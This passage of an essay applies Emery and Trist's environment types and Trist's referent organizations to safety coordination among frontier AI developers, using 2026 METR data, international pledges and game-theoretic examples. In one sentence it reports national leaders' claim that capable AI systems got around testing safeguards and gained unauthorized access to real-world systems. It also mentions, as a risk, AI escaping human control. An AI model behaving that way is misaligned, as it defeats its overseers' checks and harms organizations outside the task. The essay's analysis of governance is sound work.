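# Referent organizations as a model for coordinating safety among competing AI developers

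## What a referent organization is

A referent organization is a body that a group of organizations creates or accepts to manage a problem they share. It sets ground rules for the group, watches for developments that affect the problem, and acts on the group's behalf where no member could achieve much alone, while the members continue to do their own work. Eric Trist, a British social scientist and a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, developed the idea in papers published in 1977 and 1983. It grew out of his research with Fred Emery, a Tavistock colleague, on how organizations cope when the world around them changes.

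Trist had industries, towns and public services in mind. The idea may also be useful in artificial intelligence, where a few companies, the frontier developers, compete to train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the dangers of those models reach well beyond the company that built them, so one developer's precautions do not protect it or anyone else from another's carelessness. Whether a common body could help depends partly on the kind of environment these companies work in, and such environments are the subject of Emery and Trist's theory.

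### Four kinds of environment

Systems theorists had described living things and organizations as open systems, which survive by exchanging materials with their surroundings. Emery and Trist (1965), in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, thought this description left out how parts of the surroundings affect one another. They described four links, using the subscript 1 for the organization and 2 for its environment. L11 covers processes inside the organization, while L12 and L21 cover its exchanges with the environment in each direction. L22 covers the connections through which parts of the environment affect each other, and they called the pattern of these connections "causal texture". A manager who understands the first three links well can still misjudge L22, because different laws may govern it. Emery and Trist borrowed an illustration from psychology, in which the concepts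 that explain how an athlete sights and throws a javelin cannot explain its flight, which depends partly on the weather.

Their first case was a British food canning company. It held about 65 percent of the market for one canned vegetable, a share that had been fairly stable since before the war. The company expected this to last, so it persuaded its parent group to spend several million pounds on an automated factory that could run economically only on long batches of the traditional product.

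While the factory was being built, several things changed outside the company, none of them aimed at it. The last postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended, so cans became cheap and plentiful, and small firms appeared to can imported fruit. Because fruit is seasonal, these firms wanted other work for their machines and staff in winter. Quick freezing requires very uniform crops, and growers in the United States, where the frozen trade was large, had big harvests that were unfit for freezing but good for canning. These had been sold cheaply as animal feed until the small canners began to import them. Supermarket chains were also growing and wanted goods to sell under their own names, so they placed bulk orders with the small canners, who had cheaper raw material and no marketing costs. Shoppers with more money to spend were switching to the frozen version of the vegetable or to other vegetables.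 Within three years the small canners' cheap product had taken more than half of the market, where retailers' own varieties had previously accounted for less than 1 percent.

Emery and Trist call the management able but traditional. Managers first put enormous effort into defending the old product. Then the board split over whether to supply the unbranded trade, and the parent group stepped in. The new factory could not switch to other products until someone found ones that would sell in volume, and the company had neither the people nor the money for that research. It survived by slowly becoming a rather different business. Each change that hurt the company had an ordinary cause, and the damage came from how the changes combined. Watching its established rivals would have given the company little warning, because the firms that undercut it came from a different trade.

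Emery and Trist drew four "ideal types" of environment from this case and others, including studies of hospitals and prisons. Most real organizations face a mixture of the four, in widely varying proportions.

The simplest type is the placid, randomized environment, where good and bad things are scattered without pattern and do not change much. The classical market of economics, with its many small traders, is an example. Strategy and tactics are the same thing here. An organization does its best locally, learns by trial and error, and can survive even if it is quite small.

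In a placid, clustered environment, good and bad things occur together in patterns, so one can serve as a sign of another and knowledge of the environment becomes useful. An organization that pursues the nearest opportunity may walk into danger, and one that avoids an immediate difficulty may miss something valuable behind it. Organizations respond with strategy, which means choosing a good position and concentrating resources on reaching it. They also tend to grow and centralize.

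The disturbed-reactive environment, which economists would recognize as an oligopoly, adds rivals of the same kind. Each organization wants to move to the place where the others also want to be, knows that the others know this, and has reason to hinder them. Emery and Trist call the response an "operation", a term they took from German and Soviet military theory. An operation is a planned series of moves, expected reactions and countermoves, and it comes between strategy and tactics. The skill lies partly in choosing which move one wants a rival to make and drawing the rival into making it. The aim shifts from holding a good position to keeping the power to move at will. Emery and Trist also write that "one has to know when not to fight to the death", since competitors may need to reach terms with each other for any of them to have stability.

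The last type of environment is the turbulent field. Rivals still disturb one another, but disturbances also arise from the field itself, as if the ground were moving. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short memoir of the paper, Emery (1980) recalls that he would have been content to number the environments, but Trist persuaded him to use descriptive labels. "Turbulent" was the one that caught on, though the audience had not reacted at all when he and Trist first presented the work at a 1963 congress in Washington.

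Emery and Trist name three trends that produce turbulence. First, organizations and linked sets of them grow so large to compete that their combined actions set off processes in the environment, much as soldiers marching in step can shake a bridge. Second, economic life becomes more entangled with the rest of society, which brings legislation and public regulation. Third, firms come to rely on research and development to meet competition, so change never stops. These trends make each organization's situation much more uncertain. The consequences of an action do not necessarily fade with distance, and at any point the environment may amplify them beyond all expectation. It may just as easily smother a course of action that an organization has pursued with all its strength.

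### Why members resist a common body

No organization, however large, can expect to adapt to a turbulent field through its own direct actions. The second case in the 1965 paper is meant to support this claim, and Trist's later writing on referent organizations builds on it.

The National Farmers Union (NFU), which had more than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers in England and Wales as members, brought Emery and Trist what looked like a communication problem: headquarters felt out of touch with the county branches, and the county branches with the local ones. The researchers traced the trouble to changes outside the union. Its cohesion rested largely on negotiating price support with the government at annual reviews. For two decades, war or the threat of it had given the government a reason to keep home food production high, but nuclear stalemate was removing that reason, and small and inefficient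 farms could no longer count on support. Farmers were also losing their independence to the few giant firms that had come to supply nearly all their fertilizer, machinery and seed, and to the few large processors and distributors that bought their produce on contracts written to suit themselves.

A workable answer required the farmers to give the union control over some of their decisions, including what they grew, how they grew it and to what standard, and how most of it reached the market. The farmers hated the idea. They already depended on the union but remained, in Emery and Trist's phrase, "intensely individualistic". They felt the union was asking them to change their identity, values and organization all at once. Progress was slow and full of conflict.

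The case is more useful as a warning than as a model. Ignorance alone does not explain the farmers' resistance, because the union needed control over the very decisions that made a farmer independent. Any common body that must do more than talk will face a similar problem, since its members are likely to regard the things it most needs to govern as their own business.

Emery and Trist's answer to how a turbulent field can be steadied begins with shared values. People who cannot trace the consequences of their actions through a complex society have always fallen back on rules, such as the Ten Commandments, which Emery and Trist give as an example. If everyone in a field accepts the same overriding values, they no longer need to analyze many events separately, and the field becomes simpler and calmer. This simplification helps only as far as the values fit the new conditions, and otherwise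 it is a step backwards.

To carry such values, a turbulent field needs a form of organization that Emery and Trist call a "matrix". It uses those values to decide what belongs in the field, and therefore who does, and then works with little formal hierarchy among its members. They cite professional associations as a long-established model. Outside the professions, they think the necessary authority is far more likely to come from bodies that the state does not control.

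Emery and Trist sharply distinguish a referent organization from a truce among rivals. In a disturbed-reactive environment, the organizations are similar and, to a degree, one's gain is another's loss. In a turbulent field, the important relationships are between dissimilar organizations that basically prosper or suffer together. It matters which description fits a given industry, because a settlement between similar competitors can be much narrower than a body that maximizes cooperation across a whole field. Emery and Trist also warn that people who mistake a matrix for another contest between rivals will try to give the new body monolithic power. In democratic societies, its members will then openly resist it, which may prevent it from ever doing its job.

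The argument lacks evidence that a matrix can calm a turbulent field. The canning company shows only that turbulence can defeat a firm, and the farmers' union shows only that the remedy is hard to apply. Emery and Trist admitted that researchers had done very little systematic work on how new values take hold. They cited an estimate of ten to fifteen years for new group values to spread through one large corporation, put the time for a whole society at a generation or more, and asked whether that was fast enough. Later writers in the same tradition extended the scheme. *The vortical environment*, for instance, adds a fifth type of environment, in which bad responses to turbulence have hardened into stalemate and polarization.

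### Organizational ecology and domains

*A Concept of Organizational Ecology* (Trist, 1977), based on an address Trist gave in Melbourne the year before, shifts the object of study from the single organization to the field that a number of organizations create when their relations with one another form a system. Trist calls this field organizational ecology. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) adds the important condition that no member can control the others or succeed without them.

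Organizational ecology has another, better-known meaning. In the work of Michael Hannan and John Freeman, it is the study of how populations of firms are founded and die, by analogy with biological species. Competition there arises from "niche overlap", which, as *Competition and Cooperation* explains, means that organizations rely on the same resources. To avoid confusion, Trist used a footnote to separate his usage from the one close to biology, which in his view stressed determinism. In *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) framed the underlying disagreement as whether the environment is a mere aggregation of organizations governed by outside economic forces or a collectivity governed by its own social and political forces. Trist plainly held the second view. A referent organization makes sense only if he was at least partly right, because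 firms that can only wait for selection have no use for a body through which to change their field.

Trist's basic unit within such a field is the domain, the set of organizations concerned with one shared problem area. His 1983 paper, *Referent Organizations and the Development of Inter-Organizational Domains*, holds that organizations become a domain when they engage with a set of problems that concerns them all. Asymmetric Leadership's *Overcoming the counter-resistance of sponsoring systems*, which reproduces long passages from that paper, also includes the condition that the problems are too large and many-sided for any one organization to handle.

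Domains depend partly on how people see them. Trist called them "cognitive as well as organizational structures" (quoted in Hardy and Phillips, 1998, *Strategies of Engagement*) and warned against treating them as fixtures of society. Organizations can depend on one another for years without seeing a common problem, and a domain in that state lacks settled rules and channels for acting together. *Tracking the Development of the Emery-Trist Systems Paradigm (ETSP)* (Babüroğlu, 1992) follows the 1983 paper in setting out what must happen before such a domain can act. Its members must come to a shared appreciation of the problem, the domain must acquire an identity, the members must agree on its direction and boundaries, and some internal structure for coordination must emerge. The Tavistock tradition's favourite way to start this process was the "search conference", in which about 35 people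 with a stake in the problem spend two to five days working out what future they want and how to reach it. Hardy and Phillips object that powerful members can bend the process, including the definition of the problem, to their own advantage.

Trist thought this level mattered because Western industrial societies were "weak in the middle". They had governments and individual organizations but too little in between, which put too much strain on both. He wanted to fill the space with participative, democratic collaboration, and he warned that filling it by bureaucratic means could lead to a corporatism with totalitarian leanings.

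One of Trist's examples is Norwegian merchant shipping. Too few Norwegians were willing to go to sea, the available foreign crews lacked the education to handle sophisticated ships, and alcoholism was dangerously high even among officers. No single company could fix these problems. In an experiment with new bulk carriers, deck and engine crews worked as one and all ranks shared a recreation room. Companies, several seafarers' unions and maritime regulators also discussed which decisions the industry should leave to the people at sea and which it should bring ashore. A great deal stayed with the crews. The example is encouraging, but Trist mentions in passing that the Norwegian companies competed less with each other than with foreign fleets, and firms cooperate more easily when their main rivals are elsewhere.

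Trist's other main example is Jamestown, New York, where in 1972 the largest plant went bankrupt and unemployment passed 10 percent. A young mayor pressed unions and managers, who had been in bitter dispute, to cooperate, and they set up the Jamestown Area Labor-Management Committee. An early study of the town's metalworking and furniture trades found that key skills were running short because older workers held them and many young workers were leaving. The committee sponsored training through the local community college, on whatever shift suited the plants, and some of the most skilled older workers became instructors. By 1976 there were more than 40 joint projects in 12 plants. Many did not last, but others replaced them elsewhere in the town. Trist credits these developments with attracting a large engine manufacturer. His team had worked in Jamestown since 1973, so this is a participant's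 account, but it shows a common body doing useful things that none of the small plants had managed separately.

### Three classes and three functions

Trist's 1977 paper, excerpted in Asymmetric Leadership, sorts ecological systems by what is at their centre. In one class, a leading member acts as the referent for the rest. It has only partial control, or none, over many of the others, and has to negotiate with them rather than issue orders as a head office would. Trist regarded this as a basic difference between organizational ecology and bureaucracy. In another class, which includes the Jamestown committee, the members create a new organization and control it themselves. The remaining class has no referent organization, only a network and often a social movement that expresses values the domain has not yet adopted. Such a movement may change what people want, but in Trist's account it is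 not purposeful in itself. Once a referent organization appears, someone can act deliberately on behalf of the domain.

The two classes with a centre involve a trade-off. Members can be surer of controlling a body they created. But according to Asymmetric Leadership's reading of the 1983 paper, a referent that already existed as a leading member can also succeed, and the successful ones tend to include a wide range of interest groups and have connections to most of the important constituencies.

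The functions also come from the 1983 paper. The first is regulation, which Trist separates from operation, a task he leaves to the members. Regulation covers ground rules, the criteria for membership, the values from which the domain derives its goals, the settling of conflicts, and what Trist calls "sanctioning activities". By this he may well have meant authorizing action on the domain's behalf rather than imposing penalties, since elsewhere he uses "sanction" for approval, as when he writes of field relationships that would sanction a piece of research. If so, his list leaves open how a body with only that power could deal with a member that breaks the rules.

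The second function, which he calls appreciation, is to spot emerging trends and issues, work out with members what future they would like, and help them change their practice to suit. The canning company lacked this. Someone whose job was to watch the whole field might have connected cheap cans, rejected crops and supermarket brands before the factory was finished, though there was no guarantee. The third function is to mobilize resources and build a network of relations outside the domain.

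Babüroğlu recommends that a referent organization be funded by both its members and public funds, so that no single funder gains unintended power. The organization needs a distinctive competence in the shared problem, and its members should be able to see what it has and has not accomplished. It may be temporary if the problem is. He also suggests that members take turns at the staff work to prevent a permanent bureaucracy, and cites Emery's comparison with jury service. This rotation is hard to reconcile with the demand for expertise, because a body that has to master a technical problem will struggle if its staff keep leaving.

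Several familiar institutions do some of these jobs. A regulator takes its authority from the state and can bind firms that never consented, whereas a referent organization depends on acceptance by the organizations in its domain. A trade association mainly speaks for its members to outsiders, as the NFU did at the annual price reviews, and need not govern their conduct. A cartel governs its members' conduct to raise their profits at their customers' expense. These categories can overlap. If the farmers had handed over control of what they grew and how they sold it, their trade association would have become something close to a referent organization, and a critic could fairly have asked whether it had also become a cartel.

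The hardest part of designing a referent organization is meeting two of Trist's requirements at once. To be acceptable, it "must not usurp the functions of the constituent organizations", but to be effective, it must lead them. If it respects every decision its members regard as their own, it will offend none of them but may change nothing. If it takes over those decisions, it meets the resistance that the NFU met, or becomes the monolithic power that Emery and Trist warned about in 1965. Trist gives no formula for balancing the two requirements, and according to Babüroğlu's summary, all members must surrender some of their sovereignty. Trist acknowledged in 1983 that there was little experience of domains that run themselves democratically.

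## Is frontier AI a turbulent, underorganized domain?

Trist designed the referent organization for a turbulent field that is also underorganized, meaning its members lack settled rules, roles and channels for acting together. If frontier AI is only intense competition between a few similar companies, a narrow agreement to limit that competition would suit it better. If the field is already well organized, a new body would mostly add administrative work.

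### Three causes of turbulence

Emery and Trist attributed turbulence to research, entanglement with law and society, and the large size of organizations. Events in 2026 bear on all three causes, but not equally.

The strongest evidence is on research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes the result. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before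 AI contributed much. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The speed-up would be modest at the bottom of METR's range, but the case for turbulence does not depend on a large one, because Emery and Trist required only that research keep changing the field. A developer that built the equivalent of the canning company's factory, efficient only at making last year's product, would probably not last long.

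Business and public affairs are also mixed. Xinhua (2026), in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. In November two US senators asked the head of the White House's AI task force to protect critical infrastructure, financial institutions and popular software from AI-enabled attacks. Bill Gates then urged Congress to create a standalone AI regulator, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These speeches and letters aren't laws, but a developer planning its next model has to guess what these people will want. Anthropic's filing is a smaller example, since it includes a threshold from the company's own safety policy in a document for investors.

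It is harder to show that the companies are big enough to make their shared environment itself unstable. The best evidence is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. A test inside one company can thus lead to a break-in at an organization that had no dealings with it. The leaders responded with demands on AI companies in general, so a developer with a clean record may face new rules because of another company's accident. This resembles what Emery and Trist meant by consequences that do not fade with distance. But a few incidents do not establish a lasting process in the environment. AI-accelerated research might be such a process,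 since better models help to build better models, but much of that work happens inside each company.

### Eighteen months is a long time

METR's measurements of AI progress suggest how quickly a new coordinating body could fall behind. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

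If founding a common safety body took 18 months and task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, task length would double five times before the body opened. It would rise by a factor of 32, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of 40-hour weeks. The body would then be working with a different kind of model from the one its founders had agreed on tests for.

Emery and Trist's remedy, shared values, is far slower. They cite the organizational psychologist Rensis Likert, who estimated that it would take at least ten years in one large corporation. Ten years would allow 33 doublings, an increase of about ten billion times. That is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how poorly the two timescales match.

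The factor of 32 is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are tidier than most real work because each is self-contained and has success criteria that a computer can check. The human completion times come from people who, like new hires, have little background on the task. A long time horizon also does not mean that a model can work unattended for that long.

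Equal multiples of task length also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

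The trend has held up better than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the 18-month rise between 23-fold and 47-fold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

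Ramez Naam (2026) raises a more serious difficulty in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

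Naam's objection weakens only half of the speed argument. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, they would not quite triple in 18 months, and a competent new body could cope with that. But over ten years they would still grow about a thousandfold. Even at this slower rate, a safety body cannot wait for values to spread as Likert described. It would have to start from aims its members already profess and write rules that will not quickly become outdated. For example, a duty that begins when a model reaches a measured level of ability should last longer than a list of particular tests.

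### The case that AI is simply a race

A sceptic could still call frontier AI a disturbed-reactive environment, meaning a contest between a few similar companies. Anthropic's handling of the METR study supports this view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the reasons for them. A shared safety body would need this sort of information, and its members would have the same motive to withhold it.

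One way to decide is to use Emery and Trist's distinction between a truce and a matrix, which depends on whether the organizations' fates are opposed or shared. For frontier AI developers, the answer varies with the risk.

Loss of control over an AI system is the clearest case of shared fate. Amodei named it as a major risk at the Security Council, as did Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. If a system escaped human control on a large scale, the developer's rivals would suffer along with everyone else. Yet a shared fate does not make developers careful. In a simple example, five developers can each save 10 units of money by skipping a safety test. Each skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every developer 400 units. A developer that skips the test saves 10 and adds only 4 to its own expected losses,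 so it gains 6 whatever the others do. If all five skip it, each saves 10 but expects to lose 20. They would all be better off under a common rule, but none has reason to follow it alone. A referent organization could solve this sort of problem.

If each developer loses 150 units in the disaster instead of 400, all five are better off skipping the test, because each saves 10 units and expects to lose 7.5. A club of developers could reasonably vote against the test, even if the disaster would ruin millions of people who have no vote. The numbers are invented, but many forms of misuse probably resemble this case. When someone uses a model to build a biological weapon or attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the industry. Developers are harmed indirectly, through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, and some may even gain customers from the company whose model was involved.

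Concentration of power, another of the threats Bengio described to the Security Council, is an even harder problem for a developers' club. If one company pulls far ahead, the others lose, so their interests conflict. If several pull ahead together, they share interests that conflict with the public's, and an agreement among them could become a cartel. Companies also compete in ordinary ways over release dates, customers, skilled staff and research secrets, and a safety body is unlikely to change that.

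A body made up only of developers could therefore do useful work on hazards that would hurt all of them badly. It might set a minimum standard for testing, agree on what counts as an incident, or pass on warnings about attacks that work against many models. It would probably demand too little on misuse and concentration of power, because it would leave out organizations whose fates give them reason to demand more, such as hospitals, banks, operators of power and water systems, and governments. Emery and Trist's matrix also requires dissimilar organizations like these.

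Even a successful matrix would not end the race between AI developers. Emery and Trist expected it only to make a turbulent field more stable, closer to a clustered or disturbed-reactive environment, in which strategy and competition work again.

### Underorganized or overpledged?

The best-known treatment of underorganized domains is *Conditions Facilitating Interorganizational Collaboration* (1985), by the American management scholar Barbara Gray. She used the term for domains whose members do not yet belong to highly structured networks and whose problems neither one organization nor an oligopoly can manage satisfactorily. In her account, collaborators first agree on what the problem is and who has a stake in it, then on a direction, and then on a structure of roles and rules. She studied relationships across a whole domain instead of concentrating on a referent organization, so by her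 standard a field can be organized without a single central body.

Frontier AI has no shortage of declarations. Between late September and early December 2026 it acquired at least three prominent ones.

| Pledge | Backers | Main content | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21–22 September | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, a possible international institution | No company signed; the US, China, UK, France, Japan and India were absent on 22 September |
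| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents | No shared risk limits; the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon took part | Ten principles, including human control of AI and protection of the environment | Voluntary, with no means of enforcement |

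On 21 September, the Finnish president's office listed 20 countries as backing the September call and left the statement open to others. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. Such an institution would be close to a referent organization for governments, although the countries where most of the leading developers are based had not joined the call.

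Companies and governments both signed the Paris Call, in which they declare that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Trist's definition of a domain includes almost the same condition. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the US did not sign.

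The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened at his Scottish estate in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran further confidential discussions, which it describes in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls them signatories, while Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, writes only that the organizers drew up the principles with the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who has accepted the principles, which is a poor sign for a set of ground rules.

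Other efforts that overlap with these include a White House accord with major developers, a planned standards authority, government institutes that test models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. One could fairly conclude that the domain already has too much organization and that another body would make things worse.

The overlap is real, but mostly in words. All six countries that signed the Paris Call, except France, had already signed the September one. Incident reporting comes up repeatedly. The national leaders asked for shared reporting in September. Two days later, at the Security Council, Bengio called for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman called for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Better sharing of alerts was one of President Macron's three priorities in Paris. These repeated requests suggest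 that there is no trusted place to send such reports.

In Gray's terms, the people involved have made good progress on naming the problem, some on setting a direction, and very little on building structure. The declarations do not specify who receives a report, who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. They may also make it easier for a company to choose the least demanding commitment. Google took part in the Dumfries House Principles but stayed out of the Paris Call, though possibly for reasons unrelated to how strict each one was.

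Cynthia Hardy's *Underorganized Interorganizational Domains* (1994), a study of refugee systems, distinguishes two ways a domain can be underorganized. Its members may lack shared values, or it may exclude people who have a stake in it. These problems need different remedies, because more discussion among existing members may build common values but does nothing for the people who are excluded.

AI's leaders have already publicly committed to one important shared value, human control of AI, which appears in the September call, Altman's speech to the Security Council and the Dumfries House Principles. The agreement may be shallow, since the Dumfries House text took only a few months to draft, while Likert's ten to fifteen years refer to how long values take to change what people inside an organization do. But participation looks like a bigger problem than shallow agreement.

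The US and China have the power to organize the field but chose not to sign either of the government statements. Other missing parties have too little power to insist on a place. The national leaders acknowledged this when they asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Confidential talks among prominent people, like those that produced the Dumfries House Principles, make frank discussion easier but do little for the public or for smaller countries. A referent organization would have two quite different tasks, persuading the powerful absentees to join and giving the weaker ones a place.

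### When a common body comes too late

Turbulence can also become too severe for Trist's remedy. Joseph McCann and John Selsky's *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments* (1984) calls this hyperturbulence, which occurs when demands "exceed the adaptive capacities of members sharing an environment" (quoted in Mohrman, Mohrman and Tenkasi, *The Discipline of Organization Design*, 1996). McCann and Selsky expected the field to split, with members that had enough resources withdrawing into protected enclaves and leaving the rest to face the worst of the disorder.

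An exclusive group of rich developers could easily become such an enclave. Its members might protect their own models and secrets very well, and believe they were coordinating successfully, while hospitals and small software firms suffered the attacks that those models made possible.

Frontier AI shows some signs of hyperturbulence, including METR's doubling time and the possibility that AI research will accelerate further before any new body can open. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. If that happened, a body that needed 18 months to open would open too late. But a naive extrapolation is weak evidence, and Naam's internal figures count against it. Past use of the term is another reason for caution. Mohrman and colleagues cite studies that found hyperturbulence in entire industries, including electronics, health care,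 telecommunications, utilities and financial services. Those industries changed drastically but survived, so either they were more able to adapt than the label implies, or researchers applied it too freely.

A field can also become impossible to help by turning into what Oğuz Babüroğlu calls a vortical environment. *The vortical environment* describes a field whose connections freeze while turbulence continues unevenly. Merrelyn Emery, a researcher in the same tradition, recalls in *Fifty Years On* (2026) that Babüroğlu developed the idea by observing Turkey's troubles. People in such a field can only "play possum". Emery regards the type as a theoretical limit that real situations approach but never reach.

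In late 2026, governments and companies were reaching new, though thin, agreements every few weeks, and people who disagreed about a great deal sat in the same meetings, so the field does not look stuck in a stalemate. The continued absence of the US and China from joint declarations could lead to one. That would be a reason to start a modest body soon, since Babüroğlu's account gives little hope of starting one after a stalemate has set in.

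### Is "turbulence" too vague to test?

Nearly every industry uses research, faces regulation and contains some large firms. If those three facts make a field turbulent, the diagnosis may be true of AI but uninformative. Merrelyn Emery's later work in the tradition applies the term even more broadly. She dates the disturbed-reactive environment from 1793 to 1953 and the turbulent one from 1953 onward, and she treats turbulence as a global condition, so the label would fit a bakery as well as an AI laboratory. She also writes that the corporate world often mistakes today's turbulent environment for the older competitive kind. A defender of the theory could use this claim to explain away any evidence that AI companies are simply racing.

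The best reply is to return to the more modest version of 1965, in which the types are ideals and real environments are mixtures of them. We can then ask how much of each type an industry contains. In a mostly disturbed-reactive industry, the worst shocks should come from competitors' moves, and an honest truce between the competitors should calm things down. In a mostly turbulent one, a company that predicted every move of its rivals would still suffer bad surprises, and a truce among the rivals alone would leave most of the trouble in place. Someone could record the serious disturbances that AI companies face over several years and sort them by origin.

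Parts of the scheme have failed such checks. Emery and Trist thought that organizations in a placid, clustered environment would tend to grow large and hierarchical, but Merrelyn Emery reports that later research did not confirm this. The theory therefore makes claims that research can test. But she and her colleagues did much of the checking themselves, and she offers no independent measure of how turbulent an industry is. The reply supports using the concept to ask questions about AI, but not to measure how turbulent the field is.

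### How well the model fits

Frontier AI is turbulent in the sense of the 1965 paper. There is high confidence that it relies on research and is entangled with public affairs, but only moderate confidence that the companies' combined size has set off lasting processes in the field. Describing the competition as a disturbed-reactive race is also correct but incomplete, because the field itself is changing while the companies compete. The secrecy that the race encourages will hamper any common body.

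Frontier AI is very likely underorganized in structure, despite its many pledges. Its members have more agreement on general aims than means of acting on them, and too many important parties are not members. The evidence that it is too late for a referent organization is weak, but it is strong enough to count against a long founding process.

Trist's model therefore suits hazards that would hurt both developers and outsiders, provided that outsiders have a real say in the referent organization. It fits poorly where one developer's loss is another's gain, and a limited truce or a law is likely to work better in those cases.

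## Who should convene the body and who should belong

Outsiders will have a say in a referent organization only if its founders invite them or they are strong enough to insist. Much therefore depends on the convenor, the person or organization that first calls the parties together. The convenor usually writes the first list of participants and the first description of the problem, and those participants then have good reasons to keep both unchanged.

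McCann and Gray (1986), in *Power and Collaboration in Human Service Domains*, drew six propositions from field experience. Powerful organizations quickly gain acceptance as legitimate participants, while weaker ones must build power to be sure of a place. Convenors also need power, because they have to offer incentives to join. King Charles could bring AI executives to Dumfries House, but he had little to offer them in return for accepting binding rules. A government or a group of large companies could offer more, though each would have its own interest in who came and what they discussed.

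### Three kinds of power

Hardy and Phillips studied these problems in the British refugee system of the early 1990s, looking at three kinds of power. Formal authority is the recognized right to make a decision, and in this system only the government could decide who was a refugee. Critical resources are things that others depend on, such as money, expertise or information. An organization has discursive legitimacy when others accept that it speaks for an issue or for the people affected. Greenpeace, for example, can pressure governments because people accept that it speaks for the environment.

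Four relationships in the refugee system illustrate four strategies that organizations use towards one another:

- **Collaboration.** A small team at the British Refugee Council, a large charity, helped refugee groups to organize and raise money. Eritrean, Iranian, Somali and Ugandan groups formed a consortium for common projects but kept their separate identities. They took part voluntarily.
- **Compliance.** The Refugee Legal Centre represented asylum seekers against the government, which supplied 88 percent of its budget. Relations were friendly, and the Centre kept out of the campaign against a new asylum law. A civil servant said it was important for the Centre to be "seen to be independent".
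- **Contention.** The Refugee Forum, an umbrella group run by refugees, had two full-time employees and took no government money. It publicly attacked both the government and the established charities, which tried to marginalize it.
- **Contestation.** The British Refugee Council campaigned against the asylum law but chose issues it thought it could win. The government provided about 60 percent of its budget, and its officials met civil servants once a year for an off-the-record talk over a glass of wine.

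The friendliest relationship had very little effect, while the most hostile had a surprisingly large one. A refugee who worked for the Council said the Forum's criticism had made the Council nervous enough to involve refugees more. The Council's milder approach won some concessions but not the national settlement policy it wanted.

A group that tests AI models could easily end up like the Refugee Legal Centre. If it needs a developer's permission to study a model, it may learn to limit its criticism without being told to. Hardy and Phillips also found real collaboration only where authority, resources and legitimacy were already widely spread, and in frontier AI a few companies have most of the resources. Four relationships in one country's refugee system cannot show how common each pattern is, but they give good reason to ask why the parties to an apparently cooperative arrangement are cooperating.

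### Agreement without the miners

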